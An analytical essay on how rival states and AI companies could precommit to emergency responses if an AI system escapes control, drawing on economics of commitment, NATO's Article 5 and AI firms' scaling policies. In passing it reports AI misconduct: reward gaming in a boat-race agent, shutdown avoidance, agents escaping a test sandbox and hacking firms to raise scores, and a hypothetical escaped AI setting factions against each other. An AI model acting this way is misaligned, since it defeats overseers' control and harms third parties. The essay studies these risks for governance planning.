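# Agreeing in Advance on Emergency Responses to AI That Rival Factions Cannot Easily Block

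## What an advance agreement consists of and how rivals can be turned against it

In an advance agreement on emergency response, the parties commit before a crisis to what evidence will count as an emergency, who will judge it, and what they will then do. Such an agreement is a form of precommitment, a choice made now that limits one's later choices or leaves one worse off for departing from it. Alliances, arms control treaties and domestic emergency laws all contain examples. For artificial intelligence, the parties would be rival states or rival companies, and the emergency would be an AI system that nobody controls any longer. These parties would have to act together despite distrusting one another, and anyone who prefers that they do nothing can exploit that distrust.

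In a hypothetical case, engineers in State A find copies of an AI system running on servers that no customer has paid for, and they cut the power to one building. Four hours later the same software turns up in State B, A's main rival, where it seems to be buying computing time with stolen money. Technicians on both sides think that switching off the large data centres in both countries within a day would stop it. A's security council suspects that B staged the incident to make A shut down its own industry, while B's ministers suspect that A has lost control of a weapon and is hiding how far it has spread. In each capital, the opposition accuses the government of inventing the danger to give itself emergency powers, and the day passes without a shutdown.

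An agreement that could have helped these two states needs six parts. A faction, whether a state, political party, ministry or company, can stall any of them.

| Part | What it settles | How a faction could stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition, written down in advance, whose fulfilment starts the response. Here: copies of a system running in both countries against its developer's orders | Quarrel over the words. Did a subcontractor order those copies? |
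| Evidence | Who collects the data and what each side must hand over, such as server logs | Withhold the logs as trade secrets, or call the other side's logs forgeries |
| Decision rule | How many parties, and which, must agree before something happens or is stopped | Refuse consent, or ask for one more meeting |
| Action | What each side does and in what order. Here: both cut the power to listed sites at the same hour | Comply late or in part, and blame the other side's delay |
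| Communication | Which officials talk, over what line, and what they tell the public | Leave the line unanswered, or announce the rival's guilt before anyone has checked |
| Ending | When the measures lapse and who confirms that it is safe to lift them | Declare success early to get business running again, or hold on to the powers for good |

Factional manipulation is blocking or distorting a group's response by exploiting rivalries between its members. It is easiest where the decision rule creates veto players, parties that can each stop a decision by refusing. Many vetoes are informal. Even if State A's government has signed the agreement, the action fails if a single power company declines to open the switches.

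Planning for AI emergencies has so far focused on what action to take. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, with the response split into containing the system and then removing the threat. He warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to where they started. An agreement should therefore include terms for ending containment. His framework leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, the issues that two states in the position of A and B would quarrel about most.

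### Misaligned AI and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when the goals it in effect pursues differ from those its developers intended. This can happen without malice or a coding mistake, because developers train a system towards something they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly, and it scored more by circling there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, than it would have by racing.

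This is harmless in a game, but worrying in systems that can plan, use computers and get money. Hendrycks and his co-authors borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an agent whose only task is to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. A capable enough agent therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat.

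Loss of control is the emergency that follows if such a system gets away from its operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This is a high bar, and Gruetzemacher, who adopts the definition, notes that other frameworks draw the line more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. A trigger suits active undermining better, because a society that slides into dependence on its machines over ten years has no single moment at which an alarm should go off.

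Researchers still disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though it still supports monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. The Singapore document cites evidence that today's systems do use their limited ability to undermine control in certain scenarios. In one incident outside the laboratory, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident falls well short of the definition above. But it resembles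 the first hours of the invented case, when nobody can yet tell which kind of event it is.

### Why divided groups are vulnerable

Suppose a response needs the consent of every faction, and each faction independently has a one in ten chance of refusing. All of them will agree 59 percent of the time if there are five factions, and 35 percent of the time if there are ten. An adversary who wants to block the response can put all its effort into getting just one faction to refuse. Each faction also has a reason not to act first, because the first to switch off its data centres bears the loss immediately, while everybody benefits, including rivals who kept theirs running.

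Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The players are two movements of people. A "pro-human movement" in *m* parts wants AI to assist workers without replacing them, and an "AI replacement movement" in *n* parts wants no such restriction. No AI system is a player. The two sides fight battle after battle, each of which moves the front one step, until one side has lost all its ground. Each side spreads its strength evenly over its parts, and the chance of winning a battle depends on how strong the two opposing parts are. If the replacement movement has *s* times the total strength of the other, the pro-human movement wins a single battle with probability

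p = 1 / (1 + sm/n)

and the whole conflict with probability

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

except when sm = n, where q is m/(m+n). Put in an opponent four times as strong and split into ten parts. A united pro-human movement then wins 60 percent of the time. Split in two it wins 39 percent, in three 8 percent, and in five about one time in a thousand. Against a weak opponent the effect runs slightly the other way: at half the pro-human movement's strength, the opponent loses to a united movement 95 percent of the time and to one in two parts 99 percent, since it has more pieces to beat. Park and Tegmark's theorem therefore concerns serious threats only. For every sufficiently large *s*, complete unity gives the best odds, and the odds fall towards zero as the parts multiply.

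Unity has a price, and the second half of the model is about who will pay it. Each member of the pro-human movement faces the same offer: pay a cost *c* now, so that the movement can merge from m₀ parts into a smaller number m₁, and receive a benefit *b* in every later period if the movement wins. Members discount the future at a rate *r*. The merger needs unanimity, so every member is a veto player, and a member refuses whenever

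(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (e^r − 1) < 1.

In the example above, merging two parts into one raises the chance of victory by 21 percentage points. A member who discounts the future at 5 percent per period will accept if the benefit each period is about a quarter of the cost, while one who discounts it at 50 percent wants a benefit three times the cost.

Five weaknesses follow from the inequality. Myopic members have a high *r*. Naive members underrate *b* relative to *c* because they do not see how much the opponent's victory would hurt them. Collaborationists think *b* is negative because they expect to gain from the opponent's victory, so they would veto the merger even if *c* were zero. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for unity to make a difference, while complacent members think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. Either belief reduces the expected gain from merging to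 almost nothing, so an adversary could get two factions to refuse by telling one that resistance is hopeless and the other that there is nothing to resist.

The replacement movement makes no offers of its own in these equations. Bribes and propaganda matter only by changing a member's view of *r*, *b*, *c* and *s*, but because of the unanimity rule they need to work on just one member. Park and Tegmark illustrate this with Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter charity that the packaging industry created. Its advertisements presented waste as a matter of individual conduct, which they say split environmentalists who wanted to pick up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They also cite the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which the studios fought their own writers because they believed they could beat the AI video companies by adopting AI themselves.

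This corroboration is preliminary, as Park and Tegmark say, because they chose cases in which division did damage and didn't compare them with divided groups that held out. The cases therefore show that the mechanism occurs, but not how often. The model also doesn't cover the most difficult part of the invented case. Members in the model may misjudge the threat, but none suspects another of staging it.

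Even so, the model helps to explain the appeal of agreeing early. The parties can accept the burden before they know who will bear most of it, and before an adversary has had a chance to sway the doubters. They may no longer be willing to bear it when the time comes, a problem economists study as time inconsistency. Park and Tegmark warn that a precommitted response triggered only by clear signs of the threat may come too late, as it does in a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful policies and waiting leaves society exposed.

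In Park and Tegmark's paper, people set factions against each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave an early statement of the worry that an AI might do so. They write that AIs that had escaped control could, like the Conquistadors, ally with factions, organisations or states and "play them off one another". Few Spaniards took part in the capture of the Aztec capital in 1521, and most of the army that besieged it came from local peoples with grievances against the Aztecs. An AI might likewise offer advanced weapons to countries that lag behind, in return for protection and resources, and hide back doors in what it supplied. It might also stir up discord in countries that refused its help. The comparison has some force, because the conquest shows that an outsider can win by using the strength of others. But the Spaniards were also divided and at times fought each other, and their enemies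 did not manage to profit from it. The outcome depended on which side better understood the other's quarrels, and it is an open question how an AI would compare with governments in this respect.

Both papers make arguments, and neither reports an AI system that set human factions against each other. The experiments on how well AI persuades people are separate evidence.

### Why the question is live in 2026

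Proposals to tie a slowdown to a test result predate this year's events. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause when evaluations found dangerous capabilities, and cited a survey of 51 experts, of whom 93 percent at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should do so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that a much blunter demand drew over 50,000 signatures in October 2025. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

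In 2026, calls for a way to slow or pause AI development began to come from the leading AI companies. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of them to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text.

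The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, which allowed people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign it. One OpenAI signatory wrote that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown, while another wrote that he did not know whether one would ever be necessary but that having no plan for it would be negligent. Attracting such a broad coalition meant leaving all six parts of an agreement unspecified.

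In September, state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws also called for coordinated pacing, writing in a letter that it was probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The United States and China also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

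The objections show how little trust an agreement can build on. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. Even a sincere warning can meet that suspicion, and an adversary would not have to invent it. Muhammad Amir goes further in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. He argues that the careful version of the proposal, in which agreed thresholds would trigger a slowdown among a handful of developers, fails because neither Washington nor Beijing could confirm that the other was complying. Inspectors can visit a centrifuge plant, he writes, but cannot inspect a model in the same way. He expects more from crisis channels, which serve each side whatever the other does. If he is right about verification, a well-worded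 trigger will not save the agreement, and much depends on whether rivals can find evidence that both accept.

Designers of an advance agreement must first decide whether to bind future decision-makers at all and how automatic the response should be. They then need to define the trigger, choose who monitors for it, and protect it from false or missing evidence. Next they need to settle voting rules, domestic emergency powers and ways around factional bargaining, and then set up hotlines and rules of conduct that keep rivals talking. The finished design must withstand an AI that exploits rivalries between the agreement's members.

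## Deciding whether to bind future decision-makers

Two governments that sign an emergency agreement today don't know who will hold office when the emergency comes, or what those people will want. They can try to bind their successors or trust them to judge the emergency themselves. Economists call this the choice between rules and discretion. They have studied it closely for central banks, where they try to explain why a bank that wants stable prices can still produce inflation.

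### Why people may not believe a sincere promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a planner who takes the best available action at every moment can do worse than one who follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best course is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this and build, so the government takes on an expense that a law against building would have prevented.

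Kydland and Prescott's planner weighs the whole future, so the government was not short-sighted either. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the government can no longer influence what they did, so it stops taking that influence into account. This problem is called time inconsistency, and work on it helped earn Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. In Park and Tegmark's model, impatient members refuse to make sacrifices for unity, but time inconsistency can lead even patient members to abandon a plan.

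Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem in a form simple enough to work by hand. A central bank wants to keep this loss as small as possible:

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages or bought government bonds. The number *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and *b* measures how much surprise inflation helps, for instance by lowering unemployment or shrinking the real value of public debt. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be 2. Once expectations are fixed, the bank gains from more inflation until the extra harm, aπ, equals the extra benefit, b, at π = 2. People can work this out and expect 2, so the surprise disappears and the bank is left with a loss of 2. If the bank promises zero inflation, people believe it, and the bank keeps its promise, the loss is 0. If people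 believe the promise and the bank then chooses 2, the loss is −2, which is a gain.

| | People expect inflation of 0 | People expect inflation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank keeps its promise (inflation 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Bank breaks its promise (inflation 2) | −2 | 2 |

The bank does better by 2 if it breaks its promise, whatever people expect, so people don't believe the promise. The bank's worst outcome, 4, occurs when it keeps a promise nobody believed.

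A bank that must face the public again has a reputation to lose. Suppose a broken promise costs it one year of trust. It gains 2 now and loses 2 next year, worth only 2q today, where *q* is a number below 1 that shows how much the bank values next year relative to this one. The gain is always larger, so this threat cannot hold the bank to zero. It can hold the bank to a more modest promise, inflation of

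π* = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

which is about 0.1 for a patient bank with q = 0.9, and 0.67 for one with q = 0.5. Longer punishments would enforce more. But if outsiders sometimes mistake bad luck for bad faith, Barro and Gordon note, the bank will suffer punishments it did nothing to earn. They also expect *q* to fall in wartime, so reputation restrains a government least when the stakes are highest.

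### From inflation to a halt on AI

The same table describes States A and B in the invented case if each has promised to halt AI work on an agreed trigger. Halting replaces zero inflation, carrying on replaces inflation of 2, and the columns show what the other state does. Both states would be better off if both halted than if both carried on. But each would most like to carry on while the other halts, and each knows this about the other. So even a promise made in good faith before an emergency may not change either state's plans.

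As with the flood plain, if hospitals and banks expect that no government would dare to switch off the AI systems they rely on, they have little reason to keep a manual backup. The government then really cannot switch the systems off. An early and believable commitment to halt could change what people build years before any emergency.

The comparison breaks down because the two cases differ in who must be bound. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result appears even in a society of identical households, where nobody is a rival and the public only forecasts what the government will do. A law that forces the bank to keep its promise solves that problem, because it removes the bottom row of the table and people then expect zero inflation. Rival states have to bind themselves jointly, because if State A binds only itself,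 State B is still tempted to carry on and A ends up with the loss of 4.

Reputation is also a weaker constraint here than in monetary policy, because a state could hide a running data centre, whereas the public soon learns the inflation rate. Barro and Gordon's reputational mechanism fails if everyone knows which round is the last, and a loss of control might happen only once. Concern for its reputation is more likely to make a state honour small, recurring duties, such as reporting incidents and joining drills, than to make it carry out the halt itself.

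The numbers also depend on the assumption that a side gains by carrying on alone. Ministers who are convinced that an escaped system will ruin them too are not tempted to carry on, and might halt without a treaty. The temptation is strongest while the danger is in doubt, as it probably will be on the first day. If both sides accepted evidence of the danger, they would have less need of a binding promise.

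### Whether a society can tie its own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house that its owner would sell for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works because the seller can see the bet and the buyer cannot cancel it.

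An AI pact needs both of those features. But the buyer in Schelling's example used his commitment to take the whole gain, and factions can do the same. A legislature might forbid its government from halting before the rival does. If the rival's legislature passed the same law, neither country could halt first.

The philosopher Jon Elster took the best-known image of self-binding from Homer, whose Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster extended the idea from individuals to constitutions, but he retracted much of that in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents or the next generation. A society also usually lacks an outside party, like Ulysses' crew, that can enforce its commitments.

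Elster's point about binding others applies fully to an AI pact. Today's cabinet would be committing a later one, perhaps led by today's opposition, which may feel no duty to comply. His point about outsiders applies less between states, because each rival is outside the other and can respond to a breach by restarting its own data centres, provided it notices the breach.

### Discretion and escape clauses

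People who write a rule in advance can provide only for cases they have imagined. For example, an order to cut power to every large data centre might also shut off a hospital's records, or the tools engineers are using to track down an escaped AI system.

Rules can allow for some of this. Barro and Gordon found that a rigid rule is not the best one when circumstances vary. Suppose *b* is 1 in calm years and 3 in emergencies, and the two are equally common. If the rule can be enforced, the best one sets inflation at −1 in calm years and 1 in emergencies. People still expect zero inflation on average, and the average loss is −0.5, lower than the 0 from a fixed promise of stable prices. The bank accepts some loss in calm years so that people will still trust it after it has raised inflation in an emergency. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the emergency was real.

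An escape clause applies the same idea to treaties. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that trade agreements last longer if a government under sudden pressure at home can suspend a concession, provided that it accepts some burden in return. A government without this option might leave the agreement altogether, but every government would use the clause if it carried no burden. States A and B could let either side delay the shutdown of a named hospital's servers by twelve hours, on condition that it announced the delay at once and admitted inspectors.

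### Two attempts to bind Congress

The US Congress has twice passed laws that automatically penalize its own failure to cut the deficit, and these laws offer a test of whether such binding commitments hold.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set deficit targets that fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded a target by more than a set margin, spending would be cut automatically, half from defence and half from other programmes. The law exempted Social Security and several programmes for the poor. The first cuts, $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled that the official who determined the cuts could not hold that power because Congress could remove him. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office and postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993.

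Cuts of about $16 billion began in October 1989, and Congress scaled them back in December. By the next autumn, meeting the targets would have required cuts several times as large, and Congress replaced the targets with limits on spending. The 1990 deficit was $221 billion, against an original target of $36 billion. Because a forecast triggered the cuts, optimistic assumptions had also helped governments meet targets on paper.

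The Budget Control Act of August 2011 was meant to frighten the two parties into a deal by threatening cuts that both would hate. A committee with six members from each party had to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, cuts of about $109 billion a year, split between defence and other spending, would start in January 2013. The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced them, and about $85 billion took effect in March 2013. In April the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights, and Congress passed a remedy within a week. Four further laws, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021.

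The automatic cuts did happen, even though many who had voted for them hoped they never would. Neither law bound Congress in Elster's sense, because an ordinary statute could undo either one. But each law made the cuts the default, so opponents needed a majority to stop them, when otherwise they would have needed only to keep supporters from getting a majority. Opponents of a one-day AI halt would have less time to assemble a majority. The greater danger is a change like the one in 1987, when Congress moved the targets because it was about to miss them.

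### AI companies and their if-then commitments

AI companies have made promises of much the same form, called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay development. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must prevent users from getting that help. People who disagreed about how soon this would happen could all accept such a promise, because those who thought it remote expected the promise to place little burden on them.

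OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then published frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Anthropic's original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and thought regulation would have to follow. He suggested that companies include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor was about to overtake them.

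All three companies later qualified their promises. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

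Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow, because the company publishes a list of them. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

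Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their precautions or wait until it can. This is the mutual binding that the table of losses supports, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, and it expects to often lack the information to tell.

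Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for any one company to build.

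In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of the policy, argues that the old version's rigid promises had distorted safety work. Meeting the next level could have meant pausing for years, which he thinks Anthropic should not do alone, and he felt that this put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments. He still credits the old policy with making some of Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. In that case, engineers knew what to build and the burden on the company was manageable.

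Critics replied that a commitment is not a promise if its maker can rewrite it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another said that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but says that he always expected major changes and saw regulation as the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

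In any pact between rivals, a demanding escape clause achieves little if amending the pact is easier. Anthropic's exit from its own commitment illustrates the problem. METR's suggested escape clause would have required a company invoking it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the policy instead, and did so early. It fears a situation in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, but the July text says this "has not yet arisen". Under that text, the board approves changes after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and no competitor or government has a say.

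### Drafting now and adopting after a crisis

A less binding option is to write the agreement now and adopt it later. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They think a binding global agreement is close to impossible today, but they expect a crisis to change that briefly and want "off-the-shelf" treaties ready for it. States would settle the scope and main duties beforehand, divide the text into modules to fit different crises, and rely on existing institutions where possible. They could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who bears the cost, until adoption. The paper also calls for domestic emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions, subject to judicial limits.

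Their model for a draft prepared in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led text was available years before governments were ready to accept it, which shows that a draft can remain useful after a long wait. However, no sudden disaster prompted governments to adopt the amendment.

They compare two crises, the financial crash of 2008 and COVID-19. In 2008 all the major economies suffered at once, experts broadly agreed on how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks, although poorer countries had little say in them. COVID-19 killed millions and reached every region, yet it led to few lasting arrangements for handling the next such threat. States quarrelled over where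 the virus came from, expertise became partisan, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

Two contrasting cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that States A and B would struggle to agree, because an escaped AI that each blames on the other looks much more like COVID-19 than the 2008 financial crisis. A draft treaty would save them weeks of negotiation but would not settle who was to blame. It would also be useful only if there were an aftermath in which to sign it, and a real loss of control might not leave one. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best".

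### Choosing what to bind

The parties need not make the same choice for every part of an agreement.

| Choice | When it fits | For States A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Bind now | Each expects to be tempted to back out, each can check the condition and the other's compliance, and delay would cost more than a mistaken response | Preserve server logs, and cut the power to listed sites for one day |
| Prepare a draft | They agree on the likely measure but not on when to use it, and would have time to adopt it | Terms for a shutdown lasting weeks, with the length left blank |
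| Leave open | The right action depends on facts that nobody has yet, or a mistake would be hard to undo | Whether to destroy hardware, and who pays compensation |

By these criteria, the case for binding is strongest for short, reversible steps that both sides take at the same time. It weakens as the measure becomes longer or more expensive, because a future government has more reason to abandon the commitment and today's drafters know less about what that government will face. Where the sides cannot verify each other's compliance, a binding agreement could be worse than a prepared but non-binding draft, because the honest side would halt alone.

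The parties should make any binding commitments harder to change as the trigger comes closer. They could require both sides' consent to any amendment and a year's notice before it takes effect. A government determined to leave could still do so, but it could not quietly move the threshold in the month before its own systems crossed it.

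## Choosing how automatic the response should be

Even a binding agreement can leave ministers much to decide when an emergency happens. Automaticity is the degree to which a response follows from the trigger without a new decision. The least automatic response only requires a government to tell others what has happened, while the most automatic starts before any minister knows about the trigger.

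| Level | Once the trigger is met | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Each party reports what has happened or what it has done | Members of the 1948 Brussels Treaty had to tell the UN Security Council at once about any military response to an attack |
| Consult | The parties must meet if one of them asks | Any member of the NATO alliance can call for talks when it thinks a member's security is under threat |
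| Act unless stopped | The response goes ahead unless enough parties vote against it | Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted |
| Act | The response starts with no further decision | US stock exchanges halt trading when share prices fall by 7 percent |

Every level requires deciding whether the trigger condition has been met and how to respond. A stock exchange settles both questions in advance. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding document, leaves much of both to governments, and its drafters argued for months over how much discretion to allow.

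### How Article 5 came to leave the choice open

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Each member need only respond with "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", so members are not obliged to go to war, although people often assume they are.

Five European countries already had a stronger promise from one another. In the Brussels Treaty of 17 March 1948, whose text NATO publishes, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed that if one of them was attacked in Europe, the others would give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". But they had little military power. The British field marshal Bernard Montgomery, who led their joint command, had orders to hold the Rhine but cabled that his forces might hold the tip of Brittany for three days, according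 to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview with Theodore Achilles* (1976). Achilles was the State Department official who wrote the first American draft of the North Atlantic Treaty.

The Europeans therefore wanted a firm American commitment to fight. But the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Senate in an election year, so his officials worked from the start with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In June 1948 the Senate passed Vandenberg's resolution urging the president to join collective defence arrangements "by constitutional process", a phrase Vandenberg added himself.

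Diplomats from the five Brussels countries, Canada and the United States worked on a text that summer. An early version said each party would take "such action as may be necessary" to restore security. Senators on the committee asked whether this meant war and whether it was constitutional. Achilles credits Vandenberg with solving this by replacing "may be" with "it deems". Each government would then judge for itself what was necessary, and Congress could decide whether that included war.

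The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records that Vandenberg met with the new secretary of state, Dean Acheson, and Senator Tom Connally, a Democrat, on 5 February. Vandenberg wanted to delete "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". Connally warned that the Senate would resist any hint of an automatic declaration of war.

The Europeans asked what would happen if Congress debated for weeks, and whether a looser promise would still deter the Soviet Union. Achilles recalled that the Americans "had to admit that their fears had considerable justification". The Americans replied that without the Senate there would be no commitment at all. The final text included "forthwith" and mentioned armed force. Achilles remembered "forthwith" as a late concession to the Europeans, but the memorandum shows it was already in the draft Vandenberg wanted to change. Article 11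 added that members would carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

### The invocation of 2001

When NATO was founded in 1949, Europeans feared that the United States would be slow to help them. The only invocation listed in NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, a page last updated in November 2025, came in 2001, when the United States needed help.

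On the morning after the 11 September attacks, NATO's secretary general, Lord Robertson, telephoned the US secretary of state and raised Article 5. NATO's *Lord Robertson and the self-defence clause* (2016) describes how he then defended the idea through a five-and-a-half-hour meeting and a series of calls to member governments. That evening the North Atlantic Council, on which every member sits, agreed that Article 5 would apply "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". The Council confirmed that it applied on 2 October, after a briefing on the American investigation (RFE/RL, 2001).

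Two days later the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had requested, including sharing intelligence, opening ports and airspace, and guarding American facilities (NATO, 2001). From 9 October, seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies, and by mid-May 2002 crews from 13 countries had flown more than 360 sorties. A naval patrol in the Mediterranean began on 26 October and lasted until 2016.

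The allies took a day to agree in principle, three weeks to confirm the facts and four weeks to send the first aircraft. This did little harm, because the attacks had ended within a morning and the United States remained free to act alone. An AI system that was still spreading would leave less time. The allies also found it easy to agree, because nobody doubted that an attack had happened and the strongest member was asking for modest help.

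States A and B could still use the conditional decision. If they agreed within hours on what they would do once the evidence was confirmed, they would later argue only about the evidence.

### An alliance with an open threshold

NATO has never said how serious a cyberattack must be to count as an armed attack. Its published policy is to judge each case separately, and it accepts that a significant cyberattack might qualify. It takes the same approach to "hybrid" attacks, which mix sabotage, disinformation and other hostile acts short of open war.

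At the end of 2026, NATO had still not set a threshold for when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5. In July, its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's persistent cyber activities a threat to allied security. On 1 December, an unnamed senior NATO official told reporters that hybrid and cyber attacks could reach the level of Article 5, but that allies would decide how to respond when an attack happened. The official said allies might answer a large cyberattack with sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or troop movements, according to BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО*.

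It is also unclear who judges whether an attack qualifies. *NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, interprets the words "they agree that" as requiring a vote of all the allies. According to NATO's page, the treaty sets no procedure, and allies may assess an attack individually or together. Achilles recalled that the drafters deliberately avoided requiring unanimity for anything except admitting new members.

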